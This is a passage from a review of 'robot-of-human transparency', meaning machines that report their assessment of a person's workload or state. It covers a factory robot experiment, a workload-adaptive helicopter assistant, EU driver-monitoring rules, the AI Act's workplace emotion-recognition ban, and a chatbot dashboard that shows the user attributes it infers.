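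The average also obscures the main benefit, which is that accurate reports of the colleague's workload let a supervisor help the robot when the colleague has time and protect the colleague otherwise. Without any information about that workload, the supervisor has to treat every request alike. A simple comparison between "transparent" and "not transparent" would therefore miss most of what happened in this experiment.

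A researcher could give every supervisor the same information about the colleague's workload, with the robot reporting it to some and an ordinary display of waiting orders showing it to others. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from the robot's role as the source. Supervisors might think better of a robot that volunteers a reason to turn it down, or they might doubt that it can judge how busy a person is.

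The caveat has a similar problem. The robot had never checked the warehouse, so it could only disclose something unfavorable about it. The experiment did not test a robot that said it had checked and found the shelves empty, which would also be robot-to-human transparency and would presumably have raised acceptance. The experiment therefore cannot show that robots become less persuasive when they disclose more about themselves.

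### Accepting a request and deciding well

The right decision depended on facts the supervisor might not have known. If the warehouse held the missing product, refusing the transfer made sense. Otherwise, the decision depended on which orders were more urgent. A transfer is harder to justify when the colleague is busy, but it can still be the right choice.

Suppose the robot makes 100 requests while the colleague is busier, and 40 of them are sound. A supervisor who accepts 60 at random will make about 48 correct decisions, and one who accepts 15 at random will make about 57. The second supervisor does better despite being no better at recognising sound requests. If 70 of the requests are sound, the first supervisor does better, with about 54 correct decisions to the second's 36. A steep fall in acceptance could therefore help or harm the team, and the odds ratio would be 8.47 in both cases.

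In principle, the admission about the warehouse is more useful for telling the two kinds of request apart, because the supervisor then knows what to check. This helps only if she can find out what the warehouse holds. Otherwise, the caveat just makes her less certain, much as the age of the information did in the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* also found that acceptance did not follow trust. In its experiment, a home companion robot behaved either correctly or with obvious faults and made several unusual requests. People who saw the faults rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but were not substantially less likely to do what it asked. In the factory, trust and acceptance went together. But when the robot reports that a colleague is busy, a supervisor may fully believe the message and still refuse the robot.

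The researchers also measured task performance, which a factory would care about more than acceptance. It would be useful to know whether performance rose in the conditions where acceptance fell. If it did, the reports helped supervisors protect the colleague from needless requests, but if performance fell too, the supervisors may have become too cautious.

### A colleague's workload and one's own

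The factory robot reported one team member's workload to another, whereas Lyons's examples of the human state model mostly involve a robot and the person it is working with.

A supervisor cannot feel how busy a colleague is, so a report on that colleague's workload can give the supervisor new information that changes the decision. Lakhmani's participants, by contrast, already knew their own goals. It is therefore not surprising that the factory experiment found a large effect where Lakhmani found none, even setting aside that the two studies measured different things.

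But a report about someone else avoids the difficulties that Rauffet expects when a machine tells people about themselves. The supervisor's pride was not at stake when the robot told her that a colleague was overloaded, and she had no first-hand experience of that workload with which to contradict the robot.

The colleague could best check the robot's report. The robot might count the waiting orders correctly but miss that most of them are simple, or that the colleague has paused to train a newcomer. Such an error would mislead the supervisor, who would have no reason to doubt the report, and the colleague would lose or keep stock because of a judgement they had never seen. The experiment varied what the robot reported about the colleague but not whether the report was accurate.

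A closer test of Lyons's idea would have the colleague make the decision. The robot would ask her for some of her own stock, with or without the caveat about the warehouse, and would say that she seemed busy or that she seemed to have time, or not mention her workload. Her answer would show whether she accepted the robot's assessment of her workload as readily as a supervisor accepts its assessment of someone else's.

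## A helicopter assistant that acts on the crew's workload

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich built an assistant for military helicopter crews that estimates the crew's workload and uses that estimate to decide when to step in, sometimes by taking over a task. The factory robot, by contrast, reported how busy a colleague was and left the decision to a supervisor.

*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for a crew of two who fly a transport helicopter and also direct several reconnaissance drones. The commander plans the mission and handles the drones, so the other pilot does more of the work of running the helicopter. The assistant is supposed to behave like a restrained third crew member and do nothing while the other two are coping.

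### Estimating present and future workload

The assistant relies on a model of every task the crew might have to do. The model records how long each task takes, how it relates to other tasks, how far it can be automated and what it demands of a person.

The software first infers what each pilot is doing from button presses, control movements, gaze and speech. It weighs this evidence together and counts a task as under way when the support for it exceeds 50%.

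It then estimates the pilot's current workload. Each task has eight demand scores. Seeing, hearing and thinking each have a spatial and a verbal score, and responding has one score for the hands and one for the voice. The software combines the scores of all current tasks using a table of conflicts from Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere more when they use the same mental resource.

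Suppose, using invented figures, that flying a takeoff and finding the helicopter on a map each score 3 for visual-spatial demand, while listening to the radio scores 3 for auditory-verbal demand. Takeoff plus map and takeoff plus radio both add up to 6. If the conflict table adds 2 for the two visual tasks but only 0.5 for the visual and auditory pair, the totals become 8 for takeoff plus map and 6.5 for takeoff plus radio. The assistant can also identify which tasks and which resource caused a high total, so it can look for a task whose removal would help.

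Finally, the assistant forecasts workload by breaking the mission plan into small tasks, scheduling them and repeating the calculation for each future moment. It counts a total above a set threshold as a workload peak.

### Choosing how far to step in

The assistant can act when the crew has not done a planned task in time, when their workload is peaking or predicted to peak, or when something unforeseen happens, such as a system failure or a threat to a drone.

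If nobody is dealing with the problem, the assistant recalculates the crew's workload with the necessary task added to their current ones. If that workload is manageable, the assistant only draws attention to the problem, by showing a dialogue box and highlighting the relevant items on a cockpit screen. If it is too high, the assistant makes the work easier, for example by offering a button that carries out a proposed solution or by raising the level of automation. The assistant may take over the task only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high or extreme.

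In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot had not finished the after-takeoff checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The assistant inferred that he was flying the takeoff and locating the helicopter on the map at the same time, two tasks that compete for the same visual resource. It classified this as a workload peak and completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for support and 5 out of 7 for how clear the type of help was.

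In another mission, the commander forgot to send a drone ahead along the next part of the route. The assistant predicted that he would soon be overloaded, so it had the planning software propose the missing task. Because the need was urgent, it also accepted the proposal for him.

### Why the pilot needs both kinds of information

After the takeoff, the pilot needed to know that the checklist was complete and the defences were on. Giving him this information is robot-to-human transparency. Without it, he might have repeated the checklist or flown on not knowing whether he was protected.

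But this information would not explain why the assistant did the job itself when, on a calmer flight, it would only have reminded the pilot. When a pilot forgets a checklist, the assistant may remind him, offer a shortcut button or take over, depending partly on how busy it judges him to be. A pilot who never learns of this judgement may find the assistant inconsistent. Pilots in the Munich trials found its behaviour harder to predict than to understand. They thought more training might help, but expected any assistant that adapts to workload to remain somewhat unpredictable.

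So a full explanation of the assistant's reasoning has to include its assessment of the pilot. The same was true in Rauffet's hypothetical example of an operator who was annoyed at losing an easy task.

Pilots also need to know who is doing what. Occasionally a pilot and the assistant started the same task simultaneously, and the pilot had to spend time working out why. Brand and Schulte suggest the assistant announce in advance who will do which task.

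### What the cockpit displays showed

The assistant communicated through dialogue boxes, highlighted items, a list of the tasks it had taken over, and a synthetic voice that named each one. Most of this was robot-to-human transparency. Pilots also learned from the list and the voice which tasks were no longer theirs. This information falls under Lyons's teamwork model, so it counts as robot-of-human transparency.

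The assistant estimated the crew's workload and acted on it, but apparently did not report the estimate to them. Brand and Schulte describe no cockpit display of it, and the graphs in their article come from the software that calculates it. A reminder about a forgotten checklist implies that the pilot has missed something, but it does not reveal whether the assistant rates him as overloaded.

### Experiments with a more transparent assistant

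To test whether additional information helped, the Munich group had the assistant communicate more, and in a more human-like way (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018, *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*). Chen, whose group devised the SAT levels, was a co-author. The additional information improved participants' situation awareness, and participants found the assistant more intelligent and more human-like.

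*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) applied the SAT levels to two of the assistant's jobs, managing the helicopter's systems and planning the mission. Situation awareness and performance improved. Answers to the trust questionnaires suggested that participants saw the assistant as more human-like, but this does not necessarily mean that they trusted it more or that their trust was better calibrated.

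Neither abstract gives the number of participants or the size of the gains. The two studies come from overlapping teams working on the same kind of assistant, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The gains cannot be attributed to one kind of transparency. Both abstracts emphasise the assistant and its support, which suggests that the transparency was mainly robot-to-human. But the assistant may also have given reasons for its actions, possibly including that the pilot was busy, which would be robot-of-human transparency. In the 2018 experiment, the assistant's manner also changed, and that alone could have made it seem more human-like.

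### What pilots thought of the interventions

Brand and Schulte later asked military pilots to rate 45 interventions made during demanding simulated missions.

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
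| The assistant did not help enough | 14% |
| The assistant took away too much work | 11% |

Brand and Schulte report that the assistant prevented the loss of the simulated helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. They did not compare versions of the assistant, so the ratings cannot show whether either kind of transparency helped.

Pilots sometimes approved of help without clearly understanding what type of help it was. If all 45 interventions received both ratings, pilots judged about 42 suitable but clearly understood only about 35, so they approved of at least seven whose type they had not clearly understood. They may have judged these by their results, which is reasonable after a good outcome but gives them little basis for spotting a bad intervention in progress.

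### Showing pilots their estimated workload

A US Army experiment did show pilots an estimate of their own workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: turning off warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The software automated a task when estimated workload rose above one threshold and handed a task back when workload fell below another.

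Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, two with a panel and two without. The panel showed the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the pilot adjust how the software made its decisions. Vogl and colleagues also varied whether the software switched tasks itself or only suggested the change.

The panel combined both kinds of transparency by giving information about the pilot (the workload estimate) and the machine (the thresholds). It also gave pilots some additional control, so any effect could have come from the estimate, the thresholds or the added control.

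Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding such information by default. Their averages only partly support these conclusions. In the first four rows of the table below, higher scores are better. The researchers added minus signs to the scores in the first two rows so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, but the table omits them.

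| Average result | No panel, software switches | No panel, pilot decides | Panel, software switches | Panel, pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

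According to the report's text, the panel made multitasking, warning-light monitoring and prediction worse, but the reported averages for all three were better with the panel. Confusion over the reversed scores could explain the contradictions for multitasking and monitoring, but not for prediction, because the researchers did not reverse the prediction scores. Pilots' answers to the workload questionnaire hardly differed.

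Two results do support the researchers' view. Pilots understood the situation less well with the panel, especially when the software switched tasks itself. They also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often, which suggests the panel took some of their attention. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that showing people their workload increases it, but reasonable evidence that a panel like this has some drawbacks.

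The panel had no significant effect on trust, but pilots spent less time watching an automated task if they had chosen to hand it over themselves. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust.

### Explaining less when time is short

If explanations take attention, a machine could give fewer of them when people are busy, which is called adaptive transparency. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman tested a simple form of this in 2022 in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*. Each of the 72 participants worked with a virtual robot to rescue victims in a simulated disaster.

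Each participant worked with one of four robots. The silent robot communicated only when it needed help. The transparent robot reported what it was doing and what it had found, and the explaining robot added reasons. The adaptive robot generally gave each reason only once. When less than five of the ten minutes remained, it sent only its most important messages.

Each participant completed two versions of the task. In one, the person and the robot each had their own victims to rescue. In the other, they had to deliver all the victims to one place in a fixed order, and the robot could not carry critically injured adults. The table shows how many questions about the robot's activities participants answered correctly and their workload ratings from 0 to 100.

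| Robot | Correct answers, separate work | Correct answers, shared work | Workload, separate work | Workload, shared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |

All three communicating robots improved situation awareness when the work was separate. When it was shared, only the explaining robot improved it significantly over the silent one, although the adaptive robot's average was only two points below the explaining robot's. People trusted the three communicating robots about equally, and more than the silent one. The style of communication had no significant effect on workload or team performance.

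The adaptive robot gave fewer explanations than the explaining robot and did about as well, with no sign that it did better. It had little room to improve, since constant explanations had not measurably increased workload. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that adapting to workload may be unnecessary in tasks like this one. However, a helicopter crew under threat might have much less attention to spare.

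This robot adapted to the clock and to its own earlier messages, which software can track exactly. A person's workload is harder to measure, and Verhagen and colleagues leave adaptation to workload for future research. The French group behind the ship and factory experiments also addressed adaptation in *Integrating agent transparency adaptation mechanisms into Human-Machine Cooperation* (Simon, Guerin and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference in Malaysia.

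A machine that adapted its explanations to estimated workload would use the estimate to decide both what to do and how much to explain. If it wrongly judged a pilot to be overloaded, it could take over a task and also say less about why. Vogl and colleagues recommend making explanations available on request. A button for this would let the pilot get the missing explanation, although an overloaded pilot may not have time to press it.

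### How accurate are workload estimates?

Vogl and colleagues describe live measurements of bodily signals as noisy and dependent on the individual and the context. Models that infer mental states from these signals often work less well for other people or in other settings. The researchers considered turning raw signals into useful automated decisions infeasible for now, and left that step out of their experiment.

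Instead, their software looked up a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks. It could also project workload five seconds ahead because it had the simulation's script. Real flights have no script, so a real assistant would have to predict workload from a plan that may change.

The Munich assistant also calculates workload mainly from tasks. This avoids noisy bodily signals, but it measures the demands of the work more directly than the person's condition. If the task scores are the same for everyone, a rested expert and an exhausted beginner doing the same tasks will get the same estimate. Brand and Schulte's definition of workload includes departures from a person's usual behaviour, which could reveal some of the difference, but the calculation they describe uses the task scores.

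In the Army results, calculated workload was higher when pilots decided whether to hand over tasks (25.3) than when the software switched them (22.7). But pilots rated their own workload slightly lower when they made the decision (5.1 out of 10, against 5.5). Neither difference was statistically significant, and self-ratings are also imperfect, so the mismatch is only a reason to test calculated estimates against other measures.

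Brand and Schulte do not report an accuracy figure for their estimates. Pilots complained that the assistant helped too much or too little, which may have been because the estimates were wrong, the thresholds were badly chosen, or the pilots preferred to do the work themselves.

Even a fairly accurate estimate can produce many false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose a pilot is overloaded in 50 of every 1,000 moments, and the software correctly classifies 90% of the overloaded moments and 90% of the normal ones. It will correctly flag 45 overloaded moments and wrongly flag 95 normal ones, so about two thirds of its overload warnings will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to fatigue warnings in cars.

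### When the estimate is wrong

The Munich design limits the harm from some false alarms, because high workload alone does not permit the assistant to take over. If the assistant had overestimated the pilot's workload during the threatened takeoff, it would have completed a checklist that still needed doing, so the flight would have been no less safe. But because the pilot could not see the estimate, he could not have told the assistant that he was about to do the checklist himself. If this happened often, he might conclude that the assistant interferes at random, or he might leave checklists to it and be unprepared when it only reminds him.

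Underestimating the pilot's workload could be more dangerous. The assistant would respond to the forgotten checklist with a dialogue box, assuming the pilot had attention to spare. This would give him one more thing to read when he had the least time for it. If he did not know that the assistant had underestimated his workload, he might take the mild reminder as a sign that the checklist was not urgent.

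Showing the estimate gives the pilot a chance to correct it, but correcting it takes attention. A pilot who sees "workload high" while he has time to spare can dismiss it. If he sees "workload normal" while he is struggling, he has to notice the error and ask for help, and both are hard to do in that state. A pilot who believes a wrong estimate might hand over work he could have done, or take on another task because the display shows he has capacity left.

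Repeated mistakes in the workload estimate could also damage trust in the assistant's other messages. A pilot who knows he is not overloaded can tell that the estimate is wrong, but he may be unable to check a warning about an approaching threat. If he judges the warning by the estimate, he may ignore it even when it is correct. Hiding the estimate would prevent this, but it would also hide evidence that the assistant's decisions rest on a bad measurement.

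Designers could show the workload estimate when pilots can use it. Before a mission, a pilot could review the forecast and correct the assistant's assumptions about which tasks are hard. Afterwards, the crew could compare the assistant's estimates with their own recollections and adjust the thresholds. In flight, the assistant could report both what it did and what it inferred the pilot was doing, such as "after-takeoff checklist completed while you were locating the helicopter". The pilot can check the inferred activity more easily than a workload score, because he knows whether he was looking for the helicopter or only glancing at the map.

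## Cars that tell drivers they seem tired or distracted

The Munich assistant estimated how busy the helicopter crew were but did not show them the estimate. By contrast, many new cars warn drivers who seem tired or distracted, though they give little information about how the system detects this or how often it is wrong.

Lyons cited cars as forerunners of robot-of-human transparency. Drawing on a 2008 paper by Inagaki, Lyons mentioned systems that direct a driver's attention to part of the task, encourage her to make the right decision, or act when she fails to. The warnings that EU law now requires leave the driver in control of the car.

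### From steering and gaze to a warning

Volvo's Driver Alert System, the first fatigue monitor in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, many later systems relied mainly on the driver's steering, often combined with journey time and the time of day.

These systems infer drowsiness from the way the car moves. An alert driver constantly makes small steering corrections. A drowsy driver makes fewer of them and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The software measures these changes and warns the driver when they pass a threshold. It doesn't measure tiredness directly, so gusty wind could plausibly trigger a false warning.

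Distraction monitors usually point a camera at the driver. The software locates the driver's eyes, estimates gaze direction and times how long the gaze stays away from the road. If it cannot detect the eyes, it can use coarser cues such as head position. Gaze is only a partial guide to attention, because a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

### What the EU requires in new cars

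The European Commission has separate rules for drowsiness and distraction warnings. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers drowsiness, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers distraction. The technical details for distraction are in the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
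| **New vehicle types** | From 6 July 2022 | From 7 July 2024 |
| **All new vehicles** | From 7 July 2024 | From 7 July 2026 |
| **Main evidence** | Steering or lane position | Direction of gaze |
| **Switches on** | Above 70 km/h | Above 20 km/h |
| **Must warn when** | The driver reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale | She looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
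| **Driver can turn off** | The warnings, but not the monitoring | The warnings or the whole system, depending on the maker |

Both systems return to normal when the driver next starts the car, although carmakers may add some conditions for the drowsiness warning. In March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a proposal for an international regulation based on the EU's distraction rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

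Level 8 on the sleepiness scale means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". To test a drowsiness system, the maker asks at least ten people to rate their sleepiness about every five minutes while driving. The system can pass if its average sensitivity, meaning the share of drowsy episodes in which it gives a warning, is above 40%, or above 35% in tests on open roads. A legal system can therefore miss more than half of drowsy episodes. The European Commission explains that the measurement is indirect, people show drowsiness differently and the technology is still fairly immature.

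The distraction warning treats a gaze more than 30 degrees below eye level as looking down, which takes in the driver's lap and much of the centre console. The carmaker can add up to 1.5 seconds to the time limits in difficult conditions. At 50 km/h a car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. A review for the European Commission cites evidence that looking away from the road for more than two seconds significantly increases the risk of crashing, so the compulsory warning comes rather late. An earlier warning would catch more of the dangerous glances, but it would also go off more often when a glance was harmless.

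Approval authorities check the distraction system by having a test driver stare at points such as her knee, the gear lever and the infotainment screen. They can use a single driver with no glasses, hat or beard. The carmaker must separately show that the system works for a representative part of the driving population.

Both regulations require manufacturers to minimise errors, but neither sets a maximum rate of false alarms. They also don't require the car to give the reason for a particular warning or show a confidence level.

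They do require some robot-to-human transparency. Both systems must show a constant visual signal when they detect that they have failed. The maker of a distraction system must also tell drivers, either on the dashboard or just in writing, about conditions that temporarily stop the system from seeing enough of their faces. For example, Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a page of its owner's manual, has a section on "Limitations and Inaccuracies", but a driver who gets a puzzling alert on a motorway can't safely look it up.

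### False alarms and misleading silence

If drowsiness is rare, most warnings can be false alarms, as with the estimates of pilots' workload. A driver can also wrongly take the system's silence to mean that she is alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that she is drowsy in 20 of 1,000 five-minute periods, and that the system warns her in 8 of these (40% sensitivity) and in 20 of the other 980. Then 20 of its 28 warnings are false alarms, and it gives no warning in 12 of the 20 periods when she is drowsy.

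She will then be drowsy in 12 of the 972 periods without a warning, or 1.2%, compared with 2% overall. If she assumes that no warning means she is fit to drive, she is relying on the system far more than the legal minimum justifies. A note on the dashboard that the system misses many drowsy episodes would discourage her from making that assumption.

Researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* concerns warnings about road hazards rather than about the driver, and participants in its second experiment ignored them whether they were fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which more false alarms led to less compliance, others in which compliance hardly changed, and one in which people coped better with a missed hazard because they had learned to ignore the system.

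Drivers can check a hazard warning by looking at the road, but they have to check a drowsiness warning against how tired they feel. That feeling may be unreliable when they are sleepy, so they may dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm and conclude that the system is less accurate than it is.

In a survey reported in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025), people who trust driver monitoring also say they would tolerate more false alarms. The paper infers that manufacturers will face looser constraints on accuracy as trust grows. That might help sales, but it is bad for trust calibration if trust rises while accuracy stays the same.

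### How drivers respond to warnings

Whether a warning makes sense depends on the road as well as the driver. Looking at a phone while stopped at a red light may not matter until the light changes. In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that combines the position of the driver's head and hands with the car's speed, the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A small model, trained on people's judgements of when a warning was justified, updates a score five times a second and triggers a warning when the score is high enough.

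Fourteen people compared TriDrive with the driver monitor in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They drove the same route with each system in their own cars, without knowing which was which, and the researchers alternated which system came first. They then rated the warnings on seven-point scales.

On average, participants rated TriDrive's warnings 1.79 points higher than openpilot's for appropriateness and 2.67 points higher for timeliness. They also rated TriDrive's warnings 1.17 points more annoying. Seven participants preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference, a split too close to show a real difference.

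Wang and colleagues attribute the annoyance to TriDrive warning more often. Participants complained about how frequent and loud the warnings were, not that they came at the wrong moments. But the researchers did not fully compare how many warnings each system gave, so this explanation is likely but not established. They also did not test whether drivers paid more attention or avoided more crashes.

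Some participants praised TriDrive for reacting quickly to pedestrians and stopping vehicles. They were responding partly to information about the environment, which Lyons calls robot-to-human transparency. The ratings therefore do not isolate the effect of telling drivers about themselves.

In a separate test on recorded driving, people had labelled 509 moments, 63 of them as deserving a warning. Wang and colleagues measured how often each system scored a randomly chosen moment that deserved a warning above one that did not, where guessing would give 50%. During manual driving, TriDrive, which uses information about the road, reached 72.5%, and a model that imitates openpilot's warnings reached 56.3%. With driver assistance on, the imitation did better, at 74.6% to TriDrive's 66.4%, though this comparison rests on only 32 moments that deserved a warning.

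Drivers can also learn to satisfy the sensor without paying more attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. Its article *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that the car at the time judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. The participants drove more than 12,000 miles with the automation on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, according to Electronics360. For about half of the warnings, the driver had one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to register.

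The warnings changed drivers' behavior. But over the month, drivers spent more of the time around each alert disengaged from driving, and some found ways to avoid alerts while looking away. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it cannot show how attentive the drivers would otherwise have been.

The Tesla results suggest that explaining how a monitor works can help drivers fool it. A driver who knows that the car measures force on the wheel can understand why it alerts her while she is watching the road, but she can also prevent alerts by tugging the wheel occasionally while she reads a message. This is less of a problem if the monitor measures something closer to attention, such as gaze.

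Acceptance in everyday use can still be high. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 US owners of cars with a camera that looks for distraction and drowsiness, and 87% said they had it on for most or all of their drives. Most owners thought it made them safer drivers, and most wanted it in their next car, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). These self-reports do not show that the system prevents crashes.

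### Warnings with a confidence estimate

None of these studies separately varied what the car told drivers about themselves and what it told them about its own confidence or limits. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* examines how people adapt to the car's abilities, rather than how they respond to an assessment of their own state. Over repeated simulator sessions, 22 people used a partly automated car with no explicit limits and 23 used one with explicit limits.

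A car needs a reliable estimate of its own confidence for it to be useful to drivers. TriDrive's estimates were fairly reliable on recorded driving. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of justified warnings by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 41 points for the model that imitates openpilot. In principle, a car using TriDrive could tell a driver "you are probably distracted" when its confidence is high and "you may be distracted" when it is lower.

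Displaying the probability itself might be a mistake. US DOT's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2025) advises care with numbers in visual warnings, based on feedback from people in a driving simulator. McKerral notes that designers have minimal guidance on how to integrate driver monitoring into the rest of a vehicle.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

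EU law treats tiredness differently from emotion. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days later, give the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the ban. They apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice, posture, typing rhythm and heartbeat. They define a workplace broadly enough to include factories, warehouses and cars.

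Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act. An employer may therefore use AI to warn a professional driver that she seems tired, but the ban would generally cover a system that infers anger from her face. Tracking where someone looks is not, by itself, emotion recognition.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Medical use can include helping an employee with autism, but not looking for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. General stress monitoring does not qualify, although an employer may be able to monitor stress or lack of concentration where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone is operating a dangerous machine. The employer must first consider less intrusive methods and must not use the data to judge the person's performance.

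A lawful emotion recognition system still counts as high-risk and must meet further requirements. Article 50(3) of the Act also requires whoever uses such a system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. In February 2025, BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Act would apply in full. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so an employer needs to check which date now applies.

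Robot-of-human transparency requires more than telling a worker that a system is operating. A notice could tell the packer that the robot estimates her stress without showing her its current estimate. She would know about the monitoring but have no chance to correct a wrong estimate.

### What a factory robot could report

The table applies the guidelines to four messages that a packing robot might give.

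| Message | Evidence | Position under the emotion ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Six orders are waiting at your bench" | Order count | Outside it, because the robot uses no biometric data |
| "You seem tired" | Camera that measures eyelid closure | Outside it, because fatigue is a physical state |
| "You seem stressed" | Heart rate or facial expression | Banned as general stress monitoring |
| "You seem too stressed to use the cutting machine safely" | Heart rate or facial expression | Possibly allowed for safety, under strict conditions |

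A robot like the one in the French factory experiment could therefore report a colleague's workload if it inferred this from orders. Using her voice or face to tell the supervisor that she was stressed would be much harder to justify legally. Lyons's suggestion that a robot should notice frustration, anger or fear and offer help would also conflict with the ban in most EU workplaces, however the robot worded the offer.

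Who receives the results can also matter. The European Commission would allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results did not reach human resources or affect her job. An employer could not use the same technology to track its staff's anger.

The line between fatigue and stress is harder to draw in practice. The same camera or heart-rate sensor might be used to detect either, and a designer could move a product outside the ban by labelling its output "fatigue". The guidelines treat an "angry attitude" as an emotion, which is meant to prevent one such relabelling. They are less clear about a vague score for "strain" that combines tiredness and anxiety.

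### Privacy objections and replies

Sensing emotions may not work reliably. The AI Act's preamble notes that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. A robot might therefore misread some groups of workers more often than others. Better sensors could reduce these errors, but would not answer the objection that an employer has no business knowing how its staff feel. Workers are also poorly placed to refuse such monitoring. The Commission adds that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work.

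Supporters of monitoring can reply that it sometimes prevents serious harm. The Commission estimates that fatigue is a factor in 10–25% of road crashes in the EU, and a tired driver endangers other people as well as herself. This is a good argument for fatigue warnings, but it gives little support for telling a warehouse manager which workers are unhappy.

Engineers can also reduce the privacy risk by collecting and keeping less data. EU rules forbid the car's distraction system from identifying the driver, and both kinds of monitor may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function. A robot could similarly discard its video after estimating the position of someone's head. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the body positions they extract from video carry some privacy risk.

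Robot-of-human transparency also lets people see the robot's assessment of them and challenge it. It protects them best if the message goes to them alone. If "you seem stressed" appeared on a shared screen, everyone who saw it would learn what the robot had inferred about the packer.

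## A chatbot that shows users what it infers about them

A chatbot can infer a user's likely age or income from the way she writes, although it wasn't designed to, unlike a drowsiness monitor, which carmakers build to detect one thing about the driver. The chatbot normally shows her none of these inferences. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot that displays some of these estimates beside the conversation and lets the user change them. The lead researcher is Yida Chen of Harvard, not the Jessie Chen who devised the SAT levels.

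The dashboard shows the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the chatbot infers for the user. This provides robot-of-human transparency about lasting traits, whereas Lyons's human state model mostly concerns temporary conditions such as fatigue.

### Reading the estimate

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As the model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues use the term "user model" for the information about the user in these activations.

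They read it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the user is an adult = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the weights that best separate adults from everyone else.

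Training the probes requires conversations with users whose attributes are known. Chen and colleagues generated these by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education or status. They added the beginning of a reply to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations just before the model would name the age. The probes usually identified the attribute correctly in conversations held back from training.

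*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used the same added sentence with several other models. Its probes reached 100% accuracy on users' introductions, some of which stated the attribute outright.

The estimates on the dashboard change as the conversation goes on. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, even "Hi, how are you?" might shift the estimated age from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult. By 2025 the dashboard also displayed an estimate of racial background.

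### Changing the estimate

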